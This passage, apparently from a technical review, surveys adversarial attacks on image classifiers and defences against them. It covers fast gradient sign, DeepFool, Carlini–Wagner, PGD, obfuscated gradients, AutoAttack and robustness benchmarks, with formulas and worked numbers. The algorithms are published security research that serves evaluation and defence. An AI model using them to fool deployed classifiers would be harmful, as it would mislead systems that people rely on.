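| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range and easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are practically either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits. The RBF network misclassified many of the altered images, but with almost no confidence, compared with 60.6% confidence on unaltered images. This supports the linear explanation, but RBF networks are not a remedy because they generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions well.

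They also measured the logits of a maxout network as they increased ε along the gradient-sign direction. The logits changed almost linearly, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples along this direction therefore occupy a continuous region, which is hard to reconcile with the tiny pockets Szegedy and colleagues had imagined.

The linear account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, a perturbation that lines up with one network's weights will roughly line up with another's. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. On examples that both it and the maxout network got wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.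 The RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that the linear account doesn't explain all of the shared mistakes. Averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks gave little protection, since examples made for just one of them still produced an error rate of 87.9% in the group.

### Training on fast gradient sign examples

A cheap attack made it practical to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the usual loss with an equal mixture of the loss on the original image and the loss on its altered version:

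½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), y)

Each training step generates new altered images that target the network's current weights. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this training lowered a maxout network's error on ordinary test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, averaged 0.78% over five training runs.

The error on fast gradient sign examples fell much further, from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size had almost no effect, leaving the error at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an altered image, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

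Examples made for the original network gave the trained network an error rate of 19.6%, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples made for the trained network itself. An attack that found the worst point in the ball would have produced an error rate at least as high as the transferred examples did. The single gradient step was therefore missing adversarial examples, so 17.9% understates how easy the trained network was to fool.

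### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin criticise the linear explanation for relying on the claim that the shift grows with the number of pixels. The shift does grow, but the score grows in proportion, provided the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. If the CIFAR-10 image above has a score of 20 and a perturbation shifts it by 9.6, an image with 49 times as many values would have a score of 980 and a shift of 472. The shift is 48% of the score in both cases.

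They checked this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear SVM on each version. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits required perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so having about 50 times as many pixels didn't make the classifier easier to fool. However, enlarging a digit adds pixels without adding information, so the test doesn't show what happens when an image has many more pixels that each carry a little evidence of their own.

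Tanay and Griffin also showed that linear behaviour in 10,000 dimensions is not sufficient to produce adversarial examples, by building a linear problem that has none. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its decision, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would then also place the image between the two classes.

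In their own explanation, real images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary can separate the classes perfectly on the sheet and still run close alongside it elsewhere. An image then needs only a small push off the sheet to cross the boundary.

To illustrate the mechanism, suppose each image has two coordinates, u and v, where u is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and v is nearly 0 for every image. If a classifier uses the sign of u, each image is at a distance of about 1 from the boundary. A classifier that uses the sign of u + 10v gives the same labels on this data, but its boundary is only about 0.1 away. Ordinary test images would not reveal the difference, because the second boundary is tilted along a direction in which the data hardly varies.

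Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt of a linear classifier as its angle to the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer average, and show that it can grow without limit while accuracy stays the same. In their experiments, weak regularisation (a low penalty on large weights) let the SVM overfit by tilting its boundary, and strong regularisation brought it close to the nearest-centroid classifier. The 2013 results on MNIST fit this, since the linear classifiers with stronger weight decay were harder to fool. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

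The linear account explains well why a single gradient step so often succeeds and why the same direction works on many images and many networks. It does not predict which datasets will have adversarial examples or how small the perturbations will be. It also does not easily explain why the perturbations look so different across classifiers. For a linear classifier on MNIST, the perturbation is visible and resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas for GoogLeNet it is invisible and looks like noise when magnified. The tilting account explains these points better, but its mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and it gives no obvious reason why the boundaries of networks trained on different images should tilt in the same direction. The two accounts are compatible, because a boundary can be both tilted and nearly flat near an image.

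### DeepFool: the distance to the nearest boundary

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full ε, so it gives little information about how close the nearest adversarial example is. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) used the same near-linearity to estimate that distance.

Take a linear classifier with two classes, f(x) = w·x + b, whose label is the sign of f. The boundary is the flat surface, or hyperplane, where f is 0. The shortest way to it runs along w. Moving by a multiple s of w changes f by s‖w‖₂², so reaching 0 takes s = −f(x)/‖w‖₂². The smallest perturbation and its length are therefore

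r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖₂²) · w and ‖r‖₂ = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

If w is (3, 4) and f(x) is 10, then r is (−1.2, −1.6), with a length of 2.

For a network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of f. This gives the distance to the boundary the network would have if it were linear. The attack moves the image to the nearest point on that boundary, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. Because the steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, DeepFool then enlarges the whole perturbation by 2% to push the image across.

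With many classes, there is one boundary between the current label y and each other class k. At every step DeepFool does the following:

1. For each class k, compute the difference in logits, f′ₖ = fₖ − f_y, and the difference in their gradients, w′ₖ.
2. Estimate the distance to that class's boundary as |f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖₂.
3. Move to the closest boundary with the formula for two classes.
4. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise return to the start.

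The closest boundary is not always the one with the runner-up class. If one class trails by 2 with a gradient difference of length 1, its boundary is at a distance of 2, while a class that trails by 5 with a gradient difference of length 5 has a boundary at a distance of 1. For the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation, the attacker divides the score gap by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient difference w′ₖ and steps along the sign of w′ₖ, as in the formula from the linear argument.

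Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the two earlier attacks. For each attack, the table gives the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 length, and the attack's running time per image.

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) |
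| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (0.51 s) | not reported | 0.035 (0.05 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.80 s) | not reported | 0.047 (0.08 s) |

DeepFool matched or slightly beat L-BFGS in a small fraction of the time. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is less fair, because that method aims for a small ℓ∞ change and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the change in ℓ2. They also used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, while DeepFool found a separate distance for each image.

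DeepFool is greedy and gives no guarantee of finding the smallest perturbation, but it finishes quickly. In later tests by Cinà and colleagues, the original code averaged four forward passes per image on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, so about three linear approximations were enough to reach the boundary. This is good evidence that such networks are close to linear over short distances.

Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed that the same perturbation direction often works for different images. In 2016 the DeepFool group used its method to build universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on most images. They went through a set of training images, and whenever the current perturbation failed on one, they used DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would work, added it, and shrank the total back to the permitted size. With no pixel value changing by more than 10 out of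 255, one fixed pattern per network changed the labels of roughly 78% to 94% of new ImageNet images, depending on the network. An attacker can compute the pattern in advance and add it to any photograph without further access to the classifier.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty method of 2013 and tested each of its parts separately. They looked for the smallest perturbation that gives a chosen label t by solving

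minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here c multiplies the loss, as in Tabacof and Valle's version of the L-BFGS attack. They compared seven versions of f on MNIST and chose one based on the logits Z:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

The inner difference is the margin by which the strongest other class beats the target. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the target is the third class, f is 2. Suppose the attack changes the logits to 1, 0.5 and 1.2, so the target leads by 0.2. With κ = 0, f is at its minimum of 0, and the optimiser only has to shrink the perturbation. With κ = 5, minimising f also pushes the lead towards 5, which produces an adversarial example that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

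The choice of f made a large difference. One alternative penalised the target's softmax probability for being below one half. Near the original image this probability is almost 0 and almost flat, so the attack needs a c of about a million on average to get started. Once the probability begins to rise, the same c is far too large, and the size of the perturbation barely affects the optimisation. This version succeeded on only 24% of worst-case targets, while the logit margin succeeded on all of them. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, also always succeeded, but for random targets its perturbations were about a quarter longer than those from the logit margin, with an average ℓ2 length of 4.35 against 3.47.

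The attack must also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping the image after each step interferes with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next. Clipping inside the formula leaves a pixel stuck if it overshoots, because its gradient becomes 0. Carlini and Wagner instead optimise a new variable w, which can take any value, and compute the perturbation from it:

δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) − xᵢ

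Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the new pixel value xᵢ + δᵢ always lies between 0 and 1. A wᵢ of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, and a wᵢ of 3 gives 0.998. In the tests, this change of variables mattered less than the choice of loss, and plain clipping after each step did about equally well (3.41 against 3.47). But the change of variables has the advantage of working with any optimiser. Carlini and Wagner chose Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step for each variable.

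The last choice is c. On MNIST the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always worked but gave larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to look for the smallest c that works. In their comparison of losses they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 Adam steps in each, though far fewer steps were usually enough. After the search, they round each pixel value to one of 256 levels, and if the rounding undoes the attack, they repair it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

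This describes the ℓ2 version, which minimises the squared length of the perturbation. The other two norms need extra work because their gradients are of little use for minimising them.

- For ℓ0, the attack starts with every pixel free to change and runs the ℓ2 version. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel, which estimates how much the change contributes, and freezes the pixel that contributes least. It repeats this until the ℓ2 version can no longer succeed with the pixels that remain.
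- For ℓ∞, a penalty on the largest change alone makes the optimiser swing back and forth: it reduces one pixel's change while another's grows to take its place. The attack instead penalises every change by the amount it exceeds a threshold τ. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by a tenth each time all the changes fit under it.

All three versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack reached their target on every image in tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. DeepFool's ℓ2 perturbations were longer than theirs, by a factor of 1.6 on MNIST, five on CIFAR-10 and nearly three on ImageNet. Under ℓ0, their attack changed an average of 13 pixels to reach a random target on CIFAR-10, compared with 58 for the best earlier method. The gain under ℓ∞ was small. Carlini and Wagner say their attacks found closer examples in every case, but on CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, an attack that takes repeated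 small gradient-sign steps had a slightly smaller average perturbation (0.0078, against 0.0092 for theirs).

They also say that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to give an ImageNet picture any desired label. Their own averages don't quite support this, since flipping the lowest bit changes a pixel by only one step on the scale of 0 to 255. Random targets took an average change of 0.006, or one and a half steps, and the least likely labels took 0.01. These changes are still far too small to see. The attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

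### How the attack defeated defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and others had proposed as a general defence. It relies on a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before computing the probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender proceeds as follows:

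1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image, also at this temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same shape at the same temperature, with these probabilities as its labels in place of the original ones.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

The evidence for defensive distillation looked strong. Distillation cut the success rate of an existing ℓ0 attack from 95% to 0.5%, and *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

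The explanation is mostly numerical. The second network learns logits about 100 times larger so that its probabilities are still confident after division by 100. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the defender sets T back to 1, the softmax saturates. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 200, 100 and 0, and the third class gets a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient also rounds to 0, so attacks that go through the softmax cannot take a first step. The neural-network PDF detectors of 2013 had seemed robust for a similar reason.

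Carlini and Wagner (2016) first showed this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They repaired an existing attack by scaling the logits back down and making two other minor changes. The repaired attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels, or about 37 of 784.

Their new attacks needed no modification, because the logit margin does not pass through the softmax. The attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives the average perturbation size for random targets at a distillation temperature of 100.

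| Measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed pixels (ℓ0) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations nearly doubled in size, but a perturbation of length 0.60 spread over 3,072 values is still invisible. On MNIST they also varied the temperature from 1 to 100. The older attack failed more often as the temperature rose. But the distance to the nearest adversarial example found by the new ℓ2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05), so raising the temperature had disabled the older attack without moving the decision boundary.

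Carlini and Wagner then defeated the defence again without using its gradients. They raised κ to make high-confidence adversarial examples for an ordinary MNIST network, then tested them on the distilled one. At κ = 40, practically all of them transferred. Between two ordinary networks, each trained on half of the data, κ = 20 was enough. Scaling down the logits should also have made the fast gradient sign method work again, but it did not, and they could not explain why.

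### Minimal perturbations now: FAB, FMN and AttackBench

The Carlini and Wagner attack is slow because it searches over c and runs a complete optimisation for each value. Later attacks avoid the penalty term and adjust the size of the perturbation during the optimisation.

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack published by Croce and Hein in 2020, refines DeepFool. Like DeepFool, it replaces the boundary with a flat surface at each step, but it finds the closest point on this surface that keeps all pixels valid. DeepFool can drift away from the original image over several steps, so FAB biases every step back towards the original. Once the label changes, FAB moves the image part of the way back to the original and searches again from there, keeping the smallest perturbation found so far.

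The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN, 2021) takes an ordinary gradient step and then pulls the result back into a ball around the original image. After each step, the ball shrinks towards the best perturbation found so far if the attack succeeded and expands if it failed (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers*). For example, if the attack succeeds with a perturbation of length 0.9 and the adjustment is 5%, the next radius is 0.855. If the attack fails there, the radius grows back to about 0.9. The adjustments get smaller over time, so the radius settles near the smallest value at which the attack still works. The same procedure works for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with one forward and one backward pass per step.

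New attacks usually beat older ones in the experiments published with them, but those experiments use different networks, code and computing budgets. At the AAAI conference in 2025, Cinà and colleagues presented AttackBench, a benchmark for comparing attacks under the same conditions. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, and allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They also included attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, by searching over the radius within the same limit on passes.

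The score compares each attack with the best result that any of them achieved. For every image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack, which gives a curve of accuracy against radius. A weaker attack gives a higher curve, with a larger area under it. If A is the area for the attack, A* the area for the best results combined, ρ the accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ the radius at which the best curve reaches 0, the attack's optimality on one network is

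(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

With ρ = 0.95, ε₀ = 2.5, A = 1.0 and A* = 0.8, the optimality is 87%. An attack that always finds the smallest known perturbation scores 100%. The ranking uses the average over all networks for a dataset, and the extended version of the paper by Cinà and colleagues gives these leaders:

| Norm | CIFAR-10, first place | CIFAR-10, second place | ImageNet, first place |
|---|---|---|---|
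| ℓ0 | σ-zero (98.4%) | FMN (85.3%) | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD (93.2%) | APGD-ℓ1 (90.9%) | APGD-ℓ1 |
| ℓ2 | DDN (92.9%) | APGD (92.9%) | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD (97.6%) | APGD (97.5%) | Targeted APGD |

APGD automates projected gradient descent, a fixed-budget method, so its strong results for minimal perturbations were unexpected. DDN, an ℓ2 predecessor of FMN, also resizes its ball after each step. FMN reached the top five for ℓ0 and ℓ2 on both datasets. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that a very small gradient doesn't produce a very small step, and none of the winning attacks uses a fixed step size.

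FAB's results show that an attack's ranking can depend heavily on the choice of networks. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, FAB scored 97% under ℓ2, two points behind the best attack. On a network whose defence makes the gradients misleading, FAB and DeepFool each scored about 1%, while APGD scored 96% and FMN 84%. FAB and DeepFool both use the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary, and on this network the estimate is useless.

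The older attacks rank low overall. DeepFool was among the five worst for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and the Carlini and Wagner attack was among the five worst for ℓ∞. The budget of 2,000 passes puts the Carlini and Wagner attack at a disadvantage, since its inventors ran it for up to 200,000 steps, but it still scored 96% on the undefended network under ℓ2. Scores also varied by implementation, from 45% to 95% across different libraries' versions of the ℓ2 Carlini and Wagner attack on one adversarially trained network.

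No attack scored 100%, so several together can find smaller perturbations than any one of them. Scionis and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the AttackBench team, choose such combinations automatically. They start with seven minimal-perturbation attacks, including FMN, DDN and σ-zero but not FAB, DeepFool or the Carlini and Wagner attack. A greedy procedure repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack improves the joint result most per pass. With 12,000 passes per image, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack, the standard package of four attacks, on all 13 test networks under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. The combinations for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ include FMN. None includes DDN, the winner under ℓ2 in AttackBench, because it adds too little to what the other attacks find.

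## 2017 to 2026: the fixed perturbation ball as the test of robustness

Minimal-perturbation attacks measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but they do not establish how large that distance should be. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues set the target of correctly labelling every image inside a perturbation ball of fixed radius ε. Researchers could then compare defences by their robust accuracy at an agreed radius, which became the standard test.

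### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss anywhere in the ball around it:

minimise over θ the average of max { L(x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

The inner maximum is a fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimum is training against it. If training brings the highest cross-entropy in a ball below 0.69, the label is guaranteed to stay correct under every permitted perturbation. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Training has to use an attack in its place, and a weak attack makes the network look safer than it is.

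The fast gradient sign method was too weak for adversarial training at large radii. Networks trained on its examples overfitted to the narrow set of images that a single step produces, and had no robustness to multi-step attacks.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones. The attack on the PDF detectors in 2013 already stepped and projected in this way. For an ℓ∞ ball, PGD works as follows:

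1. Start from a random point in the ball around the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the ball. Any value that is now more than ε from its original goes back to the nearest permitted value.
4. Clip every value to the valid range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then restart from another random point and keep the most damaging image found.

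If a pixel's original value is 100 on the scale of 0 to 255, ε = 8 and α = 2, a random start might put it at 103. If the gradient always points up, the next three steps raise it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection then returns it to 108. A pixel with an original value of 252 could reach 260 within the ball, so clipping limits it to 255. In an ℓ2 ball, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation. If the perturbation's length is 0.8 and ε is 0.5, every entry shrinks to 62.5% of its size.

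Since the loss has many local maxima, PGD could easily get stuck at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The maxima it reached were far apart, with perturbations at angles of nearly 90° to one another, but had similar loss values, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that uses only gradients. The conjecture was too optimistic about PGD in practice, because the attack's success depends on the step size and the loss function, but training against PGD has held up well.

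### Adversarial training and the first results

In adversarial training, the defender runs PGD against the current weights for each batch of training images, computes the loss on the altered images with their correct labels, and updates the weights to lower it. With seven PGD steps, each update needs eight backward passes instead of one. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies treating the worst image as fixed when computing this update, under certain smoothness conditions. Neural networks don't meet these conditions exactly, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

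Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network, a deep network with shortcuts between layers, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The table shows its accuracy on the test images.

| Attack on the trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD examples made for a second network trained the same way | 64.2% |
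| PGD examples made for an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

The same network reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 7.9 percentage points, more than doubling the error rate, and the network still misclassified over half of the images under attack. Adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary network barely affected it, so a test that used only those would have greatly overstated its robustness.

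MNIST looked almost solved by comparison. At ε = 0.3, the trained network kept 89.3% accuracy against 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. With 40 steps, increasing the number of starts from 1 to 20 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

Robust classification also needed larger networks. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task sometimes assigned every image to the same class under adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the decision boundary, since a simple boundary may separate the images but cut through the perturbation balls around them.

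### Obfuscated gradients

Many defences of this period avoided the extra computation of adversarial training and reported better results. Most of them, like defensive distillation, made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR conference that claimed white-box security without a formal proof. They found that seven relied on such gradients, which they called obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, staying within the perturbation limits stated in each defence's paper.

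They distinguish three ways in which a defence can obfuscate its gradient, and give a method of attack for each.

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence includes an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding each pixel to a few levels. The attacker runs the defence normally in the forward pass but substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If the operation leaves the image almost unchanged, the approximation can simply be the identity, as if the operation weren't there.
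- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that transform the image at random, for example by resizing it differently each time. One gradient reflects only one random draw, so the attacker averages the gradients from many draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when the defence runs a long optimisation on the image before classifying it, for instance to replace it with a similar "clean" one. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the optimisation would leave alone, and searches over z. The gradient then bypasses the optimisation.

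The attacks reduced four of the seven defences to 0% accuracy and two others to 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, although Athalye and colleagues argue that a perfect attack would reduce it to 0% too. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. One of these, the network of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy, no lower than its inventors had measured.

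The 2018 paper also lists warning signs that an attack is failing for technical reasons:

- A single-step attack beats one with many steps.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger radius does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. With no limit the attacker can replace the picture altogether, so the success rate should be 100%.

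These checks can expose a bad evaluation but can't certify a good one.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Even researchers who followed published guidelines often tested their defences badly, because PGD needs tuning for each network. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identified PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two causes. It introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings for every network and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

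Two of the four attacks are versions of APGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, which can cross the whole ball, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step size and continues from the point that gave that loss.

One version uses cross-entropy and the other a new loss, the difference of logits ratio. For an untargeted attack, with the logits sorted from highest to lowest as z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on, this loss is

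−(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, whereas the gradient of the cross-entropy would round to 0. Inflating a model's logits therefore no longer defeats the attack. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and tries nine wrong labels.

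The other two attacks add variety. FAB searches for the closest adversarial example. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random, without gradients, and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for nearly all of them, and by more than ten percentage points for 13. PGD alone still overestimates robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that, on 1,000 ImageNet images, robust networks that scored between 42% and 56% against 100 steps of PGD scored two to six points lower against AutoAttack.

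RobustBench ranks networks by their AutoAttack results at agreed radii. It restricts which defences it accepts, to exclude those that only block gradients, and invites researchers to submit stronger attacks designed for a particular entry. Such adaptive attacks are still necessary because Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

### A defence that passed AutoAttack

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, is a recent example. Their defence feeds the network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, makes a prediction from each of several layers, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax rescales the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then takes, for example, each class's third-highest score across the layers. The defence achieved a reported robust accuracy of 72% on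 CIFAR-10, close to the best known, without adversarial training. Attacks on it also produced changes that looked meaningful to people, which many took as a sign of real robustness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its released code and attacked 100 test images per dataset at ε = 8/255. The baseline is a PGD attack with 500 steps, and each row below it adds to the attack in the previous row. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

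| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made for a version that averages the scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a loss based on the logit margin | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came when Zhang and colleagues removed CrossMax to make the adversarial examples, then restored it to test them. CrossMax had hidden the gradient without eliminating the adversarial examples. They used only known techniques, and note that an existing check would have exposed the flaw in the original evaluation. The check modifies a network so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then counts how often the attack finds one. The original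 attack found one for only 60% of images.

The first version of this re-evaluation ran several attacks in sequence and mistakenly measured the limit of 8/255 from the output of the previous attack instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the limit. The corrected attack in the table saves the altered images to disk, and a separate program checks the size of the changes and tests the images against the original defence.

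Zhang and colleagues write that breaking a defence now mostly means applying known techniques rigorously, which raises the possibility of automating it. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI systems can do this on their own. On one exercise from a self-study course, four of six systems cut a classifier's accuracy from 92.7% to 0.5% or less. Against some published research defences, such as Max Mahalanobis Training, none of the six got a result. The systems date from early 2025, so these results probably understate what current ones can do.

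### Robust accuracy in 2026

The best robust networks still come from adversarial training, in some cases modified afterwards. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench entries with the best ordinary classifiers for the same images. The table lists the most robust entry for each test, plus AdvXL, a larger ImageNet network not among the 186.

| Test | Robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images |
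|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 (AdvXL) | 71.0% | 83.9% | 91.0% |

These robust accuracies are upper bounds from AutoAttack, so a stronger attack could lower them. The newest RobustBench entry is from 2024, so either progress on these tests has slowed or researchers have lost interest in them.

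Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 points since 2017, but robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unperturbed images. Bunzel compared each CIFAR-10 network in the ℓ∞ ranking with an ordinary network of the same or similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 points, almost the same as in the first experiment. Robust networks trail the best ordinary classifiers by more, partly because those classifiers have better designs and, in some cases, much more training data.

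AdvXL, introduced by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, narrows the gap by using far more data. They trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned web images. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on small versions of the images with a weak attack, then finished on full-size images with a stronger one. In a smaller experiment, final robust accuracy was 52.5% whether the first stage used one attack step or three. Single-step training on its own fails at large radii, but a short final stage with a stronger attack seems to fix this.

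### The limits of scale on CIFAR-10

Larger networks and more data might in principle close the rest of the gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far this could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss under attack to a formula of the form

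loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, while E remains. Other versions of the formula also account for the quality of the synthetic images.

The fits helped them choose better training settings, which raised robust accuracy to 73.7%, a record at the time. The fits also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. This is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their best network, so the exact value of the ceiling rests on a very long extrapolation.

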